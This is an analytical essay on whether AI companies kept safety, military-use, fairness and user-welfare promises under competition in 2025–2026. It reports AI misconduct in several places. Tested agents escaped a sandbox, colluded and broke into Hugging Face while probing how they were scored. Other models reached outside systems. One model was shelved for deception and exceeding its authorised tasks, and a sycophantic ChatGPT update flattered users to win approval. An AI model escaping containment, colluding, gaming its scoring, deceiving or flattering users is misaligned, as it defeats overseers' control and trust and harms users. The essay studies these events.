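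If the companies were instead replacing rules that didn't work, each change should follow a failure, and the new rule should serve the same purpose as the old one. Several smaller revisions fit this explanation better. Anthropic missed a testing deadline before relaxing it, and its rewritten threshold for biological weapons is weaker in one way and stricter in another. Version 3.0 covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams build weapons far worse than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, a model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder, but the threshold now includes weapons only as damaging as COVID-19.

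The duty to pause fits much less well. Anthropic had never used it, so the company couldn't have learned from experience that pausing failed. The new reports also don't serve the same purpose, because Anthropic can disclose a danger in them and still add to it. Anthropic had learned that governments were not going to bind its competitors any time soon, which made keeping the duty alone a greater competitive disadvantage.

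Version 3.0 also helps show whether a company would have dropped its promise if all its rivals had been obliged to keep it, which is usually impossible to know. Anthropic still recommends strict safeguards for the whole industry, and it promises to delay if all its competitors can show that they are careful. By its own account, then, rivals are the reason it no longer makes the promise unconditionally. Such a statement is easy to make while the condition is unlikely to be met. But it is specific, and it is more awkward for Anthropic than blaming badly designed tests would have been, so competition is the best explanation for this change. The case is weaker for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their clauses express explicit concern about competitors but don't show that it outweighed other reasons for revising the frameworks.

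Competition does not explain everything Anthropic has done since. In November 2026, the company delayed a training run and adopted an experimental waiting period. Lotz reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. The wait is very short compared with the open-ended pause of 2023, but it doesn't depend on what any rival does.

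## What companies did when keeping a promise was costly

Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 was one of several occasions in 2025 and 2026 when an AI company had to decide whether to give up time, money or a customer for the sake of caution. These choices are better evidence of a company's priorities than its safety framework, because a company gives up little by writing one. But they are easy to misread, since a company can present a delay as a sacrifice when it had other reasons to wait.

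### Testing in days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check new models for danger. Testers of GPT-4 had about six months. People familiar with the process blamed pressure from rivals. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

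OpenAI's reply may be true of checks that someone has already designed, because a computer can repeat them quickly. But automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to look for, and a tester of GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

Cutting testing from six months to one week saves about 25 weeks, in a race where Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". Economic theory predicts that companies will shorten a test before they change the promise to run it. OpenAI did both at about the same time, adding its competitor clause that same month. Outsiders still can't tell whether the shorter tests were worse, or by how much.

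### Holding back Mythos

A year later Anthropic held back a model it could have sold. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. On 9 June it put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. The restriction cost Anthropic roughly two months of general sales.

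Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The review found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. If rivals were close to the trend, Anthropic could wait two months and still be ahead. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts that a company with such a lead will be careful. Calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises how powerful it is, so the restriction may have helped later sales.

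### The Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's pause

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Anthropic's models also got into outside systems that summer, after the company accidentally left them connected to the internet during tests.

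In August OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra, and paused some other model work. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Astra had played no part in the break-in, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they behaved in ways their developers did not intend.

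A written threshold seems to have influenced this decision, even though OpenAI announced at the same time that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for its closest rival to do so. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Race models that focus mainly on a rival's progress would not predict OpenAI's choice.

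Competition for staff may help explain the pause. OpenAI had recently lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or on the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, the pause delayed OpenAI's work but helped it keep people who are hard to replace.

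### Four rivals in nine hours

On 12 September the heads of four competing laboratories endorsed slower development. Dario Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. in Washington, and Elon Musk agreed with it an hour later. Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The endorsements required the companies to give up almost nothing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to only one step on its own, which was to give the embedded evaluators access. Limits on speed would come later, through coordination that would give companies time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company can sincerely want a slowdown on those terms and still refuse to slow down alone.

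Altman may have given up more by announcing that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company. Anthropic raised $81 billion from its share sale two months later, so OpenAI may have passed up a similar sum. But companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and OpenAI can still hold one later.

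Politics probably explains the timing better than competition does. The four companies had different positions in the market, yet they took the same side within hours, 52 days before congressional elections. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Endorsing a slowdown may have been the companies' best chance of avoiding harsher rules. As recently as June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported that the two leading companies disagreed. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments should determine the rules.

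But over the summer the companies had also learned of new reasons to slow down. Amodei gave two in his essay: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a devoted collective, some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. Because the incident and the political pressure came so close together, the date alone doesn't show how much each mattered.

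David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in the companies' favour.

Sixteen days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it went about a month without a new flagship and lost some of the money it had spent on the shelved model. But businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might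 have held this model back for commercial reasons alone.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of Amodei's essay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentions a release in its headline, but the article describes a delay in training.

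Anthropic's delay applies only to one future model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The company can go on selling its current models and improving them through reinforcement learning, the second stage, which teaches a model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. The delay will probably make the next model come out later, but Anthropic has not said by how much.

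A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival. Amodei wrote that the lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that. The day before the announcement, CA23 (2026) predicted in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic would end up leading by less than a month. If that is right, waiting six weeks could put the company behind.

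Anthropic also moved some staff from making its models more capable to safety and security work. It had already reassigned dozens of technical employees indefinitely, and Nolan reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The reassignments may matter more than the delay because they will last beyond January.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted more time to protect the new model from theft and improve its alignment. The company was also under pressure from people it had once considered allies. Days before Anthropic's stock market debut on 19 November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe laboratory. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the debut.

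OpenAI's troubles that autumn meant that Anthropic lost less by waiting. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much as waiting had slowed Anthropic. In the worked example with four promises, the company lost three times as much from a day's delay when its rival wasn't waiting too. If Anthropic and OpenAI each lost about six weeks, neither gained much on the other, although companies such as Google could still catch up with both.

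### Were these sacrifices?

Ortutay reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher, at $106.45, on the day of the announcement. The price would probably have fallen if investors had expected the delay to do serious damage, so the rise suggests that the delay cost the company little or was even profitable.

But the share price of a newly listed company is a poor measure of one decision. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before. By the last close before the announcement, they had recovered to $91.88, a rise of more than 10% within days. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some investors may have bought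 shares because Anthropic had a remarkable unreleased model.

Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after its share sale, which also reduced its risk, because a fall in the share price would have hurt it much less than before the sale. The company also benefits from better protection against theft, because its models are among its most valuable property.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real. Anthropic might have just finished a round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next few weeks on reinforcement learning. The announcement alone can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay, and METR's staff inside the company may also be able to check how it uses its computers.

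Even a company that wants to slow down for moral reasons may benefit from doing so. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the calls for a slowdown may be sincere, but that the companies could also use the time to deal with "overhangs" that rapid advances have created. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though this hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it little choice, in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

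Others object that the delay is too small to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. On that view, the six-week delay could have been a sacrifice for Anthropic without making anyone safer. Anthropic itself wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build the next one, far longer than its own 14 days.

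Anthropic probably gave up the most for caution before the race began. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had held back its first Claude model for about six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. This is his account of his own company. Claude came out in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. The delay may have lost Anthropic an enormous market, but the company couldn't have known that in 2022, because nobody knew how popular chatbots would become.

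The two companies have since begun to exchange information that laboratories rarely share. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well its models predict text before reinforcement learning. He suggested that each company set limits on this measure and cross them only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

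Publishing these figures helps rivals see how quickly each company is improving. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can more easily keep to a safe pace when they can see one another's progress, so giving up this secrecy could be useful. A limit of this kind would also be more demanding than a six-week delay, because a company would have to wait until it met a standard, however long that took. Neither company has yet bound itself to such a limit.

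### Three companies and the military

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on using its technology for warfare from its usage policies without announcing the change, though it kept a rule against using its tools to develop weapons. A year later, Google withdrew its weapons pledge in a blog post. Both companies could then sell more to the military, but neither is known to have faced an ultimatum from a particular customer, so we can't say what keeping their promises would have cost them.

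Anthropic did face an ultimatum. It already sold Claude to the Pentagon under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to require "any lawful use" in AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's account of the dispute, reports that Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree.

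Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be critical for defence, but said current models were "simply not reliable enough" to control them. He was also concerned that the law on surveillance had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

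The Pentagon had threatened either to label Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to force the company to remove its limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. The Pentagon carried out the first threat, and on 6 March ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

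The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to PC Gamer. If the designation cost Anthropic "billions", as the company says, the penalty was at least ten times as large as the contract. The "billions" figure deserves some doubt because Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. Amodei said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the vast majority of customers were unaffected. Refusal also brought Anthropic some rewards, including app downloads and an open letter of support from more than 300 Google and OpenAI employees.

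Most of this penalty arose because the customer was a government that could discourage others from buying from Anthropic. In competition as economists usually understand it, a company loses one contract when a customer prefers another supplier. Competition still mattered, because the Pentagon could punish Anthropic more easily when another company was ready to replace it.

Keeping the promise also made Anthropic look unreliable to its customer. A Pentagon official, Emil Michael, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael said this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested a misunderstanding, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular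 military operations. Whoever was right, a customer that worries about interruptions will prefer a supplier that asks fewer questions. That preference would weaken promises that require a company to monitor how customers use its products.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation. The majority held that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, since the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

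### Did refusing change what the Pentagon obtained?

According to the replacement excuse, the Pentagon would get the same service from someone else. Within hours, it had a new supplier, OpenAI. OpenAI agreed to let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", the kind of language Anthropic had refused, but announced limits that sounded much like Anthropic's. It ruled out using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

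The talks with Anthropic had broken down mainly over surveillance. According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, which draws on New York Times reporting, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law, but wanted a legally binding promise that the Pentagon would not use it on bulk commercial data about Americans. The table compares this position with the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI strengthened three days after announcing the deal.

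| Use | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's first terms | OpenAI's terms from 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Not allowed | Not allowed where law or Pentagon policy requires human control; models run only in the cloud | No change |
| Commercial data on Americans | Binding ban on bulk analysis | Ban on "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Ban on deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data |
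| Work for the NSA | Allowed for some classified material | No published exclusion | Not allowed without a new agreement |

OpenAI's first terms support the replacement excuse fairly well. Their ban on unconstrained monitoring might not cover purchased data, because Pentagon agencies have argued that they can lawfully buy and search such data without a warrant. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, conceded that the company could not stop an agency from buying it. OpenAI's contract added little to the Pentagon's existing rules on weapons, though OpenAI argued that a model running only in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon.

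Unlike the first version, the second covers, on paper, the purchased data that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon analyse. OpenAI negotiated the change after widespread criticism, and there would probably have been much less criticism if Anthropic had quietly signed in February. Anthropic's refusal did not deprive the Pentagon of a supplier, but it may have made OpenAI's terms a public issue and so limited what the Pentagon obtained.

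How much it achieved depends on a contract that the public can't read. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) notes that the new clause bars only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Intelligence agencies have long used such words to permit collecting Americans' data while spying on foreigners. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the contract excluded the NSA. Carson co-founded a political group that takes money from Anthropic, but a former Pentagon official with no such declared connection had similar doubts about the wording.

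OpenAI says its agreement protects people better than Anthropic's original contract did. It runs its own software filters, keeps its own engineers involved, and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. It also says the contract refers to current surveillance and weapons laws, so a later change in the law would not loosen the limits. The technical controls could matter more than the contract's wording, but the published extracts don't settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use. Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman, in a comment quoted by Transformer, said the answer depends on language that OpenAI has not released.

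Suppose Anthropic's acceptance would have led to 100 units of harm. If OpenAI's limits fail completely, the refusal prevented none of that harm, except for any that switching suppliers delayed. If the limits prevent 60 units and OpenAI adopted them because of the dispute, the refusal prevented 60. The excuse that a competitor would do the work anyway assumes the first case, but the evidence fits anything between the two.

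OpenAI did not publicly use the replacement excuse to defend its deal. It said that the military needed good AI and that it wanted to calm the dispute, asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, and insisted that it shared Anthropic's limits. Bartling and Özdemir found that the excuse loses its force when people agree that an action is wrong. OpenAI's reluctance to be seen as accepting mass surveillance suggests that a similar norm existed here, though it may have influenced the company's announcements without changing its contract.

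The refusal could still make things worse in the long run. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, OpenAI will know what it could lose by enforcing its limits against the Pentagon's wishes. Anthropic's refusal would then have led to both better terms from the next supplier and a ruling that makes those terms harder to defend.

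### What the kept promises have in common

Few of these decisions kept a promise in the strict sense. Anthropic's refusal did, because its limits were already in its terms, and OpenAI's slower release of Astra followed a threshold in its framework. Anthropic's current safety framework did not clearly require the training delay. Companies sometimes show restraint they never promised, but outsiders can't count on them to repeat it.

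Each case of restraint involved a yes-or-no decision that outsiders could notice, such as whether to release a model or sign a contract. By contrast, OpenAI could shorten its tests gradually, and the public learned of it only because people talked to a newspaper. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict this difference. But companies also like to announce their own restraint, so visible cases are more likely to be known.

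The companies could also afford what they gave up. Anthropic had a strong model when it restricted Mythos and had just raised a record sum when it announced the training delay. The Pentagon contract was small compared with the sums investors were offering Anthropic. None of these decisions threatened a company's survival, so they don't test Shleifer's prediction that owners abandon their principles when they can no longer afford them.

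In most of the release decisions, the danger also threatened the company. An AI model that attacks other firms can get its developer sued, and one that deceives its users is hard to sell. A stolen model could end a company's lead. Mass surveillance is different because it would mainly harm people who are not Anthropic's customers. Staff and users rewarded Anthropic for its refusal anyway, perhaps because the dispute was public and easy to understand.

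Finally, OpenAI and Anthropic held back models for only weeks or a couple of months, and neither accepted an open-ended pause. The only limits that Anthropic has kept indefinitely despite severe consequences are its two restrictions on military use, which do not slow its next model. Under competitive pressure, companies seem more willing to keep a promise that drives away a customer, even a very powerful one, than a promise that could make them lose the AI race.

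## Fairness and welfare: what staffing and product records show

Companies' promises about fairness and welfare seldom lead to a confrontation as public as Anthropic's with the Pentagon, and companies publish little that outsiders could use to check whether they keep those promises. Staff lists, product decisions and contracts are better evidence. Much of this evidence became public through leaks and lawsuits, so it leans towards bad news, partly because employees rarely leak records of fairness reviews that went well.

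### Ethics teams before and after ChatGPT

Between 2020 and 2023, four large technology companies cut or broke up teams that studied the social effects of their AI, or lost the people who led them.

| Date | Company | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to February 2021 | Google | Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, left | Dispute over a research paper |
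| September 2022 | Meta | Disbanded its Responsible Innovation team | Falling revenue |
| November 2022 | Twitter | Cut nearly all of its machine learning ethics team | New owner and heavy debt |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team | 10,000 job cuts across the company |
| November 2023 | Meta | Split up its Responsible AI team | Moved most of the staff to generative AI |

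Three of the five changes came before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, so the race that followed the launch cannot have caused all five. Elon Musk had just bought Twitter and dismissed about half its employees, so the loss of its ethics team is weak evidence about competition in AI.

Google's dispute with Gebru had more to do with its commercial interests than with a particular rival. She had co-written a paper on the dangers of large language models, which Google already used in its search engine. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later.

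Microsoft's closure of its Ethics and Society team has the clearest link to competition. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported that the team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. A vice president told staff at the time that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. But Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes its internal rules, and reported in 2024 that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI.

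Staffing numbers can also make a company look better than it is, because a larger team may still be unable to stop anything. A few months after losing both leaders of its ethical AI team, Google said it would double its AI ethics staff to 200.

### How a review body keeps its title and loses its authority

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) studies this problem at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. *Ethics suppression* means that a company's formal ethical oversight has little effect on its decisions. The people who set up the oversight may have been sincere, unlike in *ethics washing*, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

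Frimpong describes how reviews can weaken without anyone deciding to abolish them. As launches speed up, reviewers get less time. Managers treat them as advisers who can object to a launch but can't delay it. Responsibility spreads across legal, policy, engineering and product teams, so it's unclear who has to answer an objection. Meanwhile, the company keeps publishing principles and reports, and outsiders see no change.

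The account is plausible, but the study is weak evidence that competition is to blame. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews, and acknowledges that such documents can't reveal confidential discussions or a company's intentions. Frimpong also chose only companies that faced strong competition and had already had public controversies over ethics. Without a company that faced less competition for comparison, we can't tell whether competition made the difference. Frimpong's source for Google's cuts to its ethics staff is an article from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

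The Microsoft case also shows that the theory is hard to refute, because it fits both conflict and the absence of conflict. Frimpong finds less visible conflict at Microsoft, despite the well-publicised end of the Ethics and Society team, but still counts it as a company at risk of ethics suppression. The theory would be easier to test by asking, as Frimpong recommends, whether reviewers have the power to stop a launch, and then counting how often they use it, but companies don't publish those counts.

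### Fairness and federal politics

Since 2025, American companies have had political reasons to do less about fairness. In April, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of *disparate impact*, in which a rule unintentionally harms one group more than another. Much of the discrimination an audit of an AI model would find is of this kind. In July he signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The order required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and described diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI.

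Neither order stops a company from testing its models for discrimination. But if the government stops bringing such cases, companies risk less by skipping an audit. In the worked example with four promises, the discrimination audit did not survive without a legal penalty.

The July order also mixes politics with competition, because the government is a customer. A company that refuses its terms can lose a contract to one that accepts them. But the terms apply to every supplier. A political cause would produce change across several companies at once, and there is some sign of this. In April 2025 Meta said it was working to remove a left-leaning bias from its Llama models. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October, and Anthropic published one in November.

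Treating political views evenly is a kind of fairness, so these companies have not abandoned the subject. But a test of political bias doesn't measure whether a hiring model rejects more Black applicants than white ones. The political climate, competition, or both could have caused the decline in bias reporting that Reuel and colleagues found.

Even before Trump returned to office, companies also had a commercial reason to be wary of fairness measures. In February 2024 Google's Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers when users asked for German soldiers of 1943, apparently because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. Google apologised and stopped Gemini from drawing people for several months. Embarrassment in front of customers gives a company a reason to improve a badly made safeguard, but also a temptation to drop it.

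The 2025 orders came too late to explain the team closures of 2020 to 2023. In the fairness record, one closure has a documented link to competition, and several have other likely causes. Politics could explain the later change of emphasis at least as well as competition could.

### The flattering update

The evidence on users is much richer because reporters and courts have obtained accounts of particular decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

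In April 2025 OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It tested several versions on a small number of users, who preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to praise users and to keep them talking, but OpenAI released it anyway. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Users complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

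OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's flattery partly to a new training reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Users tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

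The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that some testers felt the model was slightly off but that nobody explicitly flagged flattery in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a channel to discuss flattery. In both accounts, the company put users' approval ahead of its reviewers' doubts. The reviewers did their job but had no power to delay the launch, which makes this an example of Frimpong's mechanism, and a better-documented one than any in the study.

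It's less clear that rivals caused the decision, since a monopolist would also want users to come back. The role of competition is clearer in October, when the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot released in August wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

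The goal of increasing use may conflict with users' welfare. In research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. But a company that aims for more use without knowing which users it will attract risks harming the most vulnerable. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people.

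Some users pressed OpenAI to take more of that risk. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, they complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was still about 100,000 people and reported that they were protesting the removal. OpenAI did not reverse its decision, but it had waited until few customers still used the model.

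OpenAI also promised in 2025 to treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch, even if users liked the model. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, which suggests that it has kept this promise at least once.

### Which protections came before the lawsuits

Adam Raine, a California teenager, took his own life in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in the first lawsuit to accuse the company of causing a death. The table lists the main protections and lawsuits in chronological order.

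| Date | OpenAI's protections | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdraws the flattering update | |
| Early August 2025 | Adds reminders to take breaks; releases GPT-5, which flatters less | |
| Late August 2025 | | Adam Raine's parents sue |
| September 2025 | Adds parental controls | |
| October 2025 | Improves how ChatGPT responds to people in distress | |
| January 2026 | Reports that it estimates users' ages in most markets | |
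| February 2026 | Removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | |
| June 2026 | | Florida sues, the first state to do so |
| August 2026 | Releases ChatGPT for Teens | |
| October 2026 | | Eight more states sue |
| November 2026 | | Oregon sues |

OpenAI made its model less flattering for all users before anyone had sued it over a death. Bad publicity and the company's own research seem to have been enough to prompt that change. Most of its protections for teenagers came after the Raine suit. The timing alone doesn't prove that the suit caused them, since OpenAI may already have been working on parental controls. But the company had known about related dangers for years. In 2020 its staff debated whether an AI companion app should use its technology, after a policy researcher, Gretchen Krueger, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing advice about suicide. Krueger later said that some of the harm "was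 not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by presenting ChatGPT as safe. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the October suits allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Florida objects to a memory feature that OpenAI switched on by default, saying it draws users into longer and more personal conversations. In its *Complaint* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office blames these harms on an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race".

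These are accusations, and they are weaker evidence than the number of states suggests. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight October suits share lawyers and contain large identical passages, so they should count more or less as one case. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, but concern about children and chatbots is bipartisan. In 2025, more than 40 attorneys general from both parties signed a letter to AI companies on the subject, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office published. *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reports the suit by Oregon, whose attorney general is a Democrat.

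OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other products lack, and that no system can be perfect. It also said it wants policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune notes that many of the incidents in the suits may date from before ChatGPT for Teens. The states doubt that the current version is safer, and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, found that some of its protections don't work as intended.

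OpenAI's request for common rules is what economic theory would predict, since a less engaging chatbot may lose teenagers to a rival not bound by the same limits. Meta took a similar position. After agreeing in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and make Facebook and Instagram safer for children, it urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. A settlement of that size also gives every chatbot maker a reason to act before a state sues it.

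### People who label and moderate data

AI companies need people to write example answers, rate models' output and label material that a model should refuse to produce. They usually hire these workers through contractors, which makes it easy to promise good working conditions and hard to check whether the workers get them.

In January 2023, TIME reported that Kenyan workers had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, murder and self-harm so that OpenAI could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI paid the contractor, Sama, $12.50 an hour, of which the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama said its rate also covered costs such as buildings and managers. Sama offered counselling, but workers told TIME that the sessions were rare and didn't help.

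OpenAI could have afforded better pay despite competition. The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. ChatGPT had not yet been released, so OpenAI had no mass-market product to defend. Neglect explains the conditions better than pressure from rivals does, as in the worked example, where the company never funded counselling for its data workers. Competition among contractors may have played a part, since a contractor that pays its workers more has to charge its clients more.

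Sama ended the work eight months early, after a dispute over a related project to collect illegal images. Some workers lost their jobs, and others moved to lower-paid work. In early 2023 Sama stopped moderating posts for Facebook, and Meta gave the work to another contractor, Majorel. More than 180 moderators sued, claiming that Sama had dismissed them unlawfully and that Majorel had refused to hire them because they had worked at Sama. A doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that the moderators could sue Meta itself.

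The workers were therefore vulnerable both while the contract lasted and when it ended. Criticism can make this worse, because a company embarrassed by conditions at one contractor may find it easier to move the work elsewhere than to improve the conditions.

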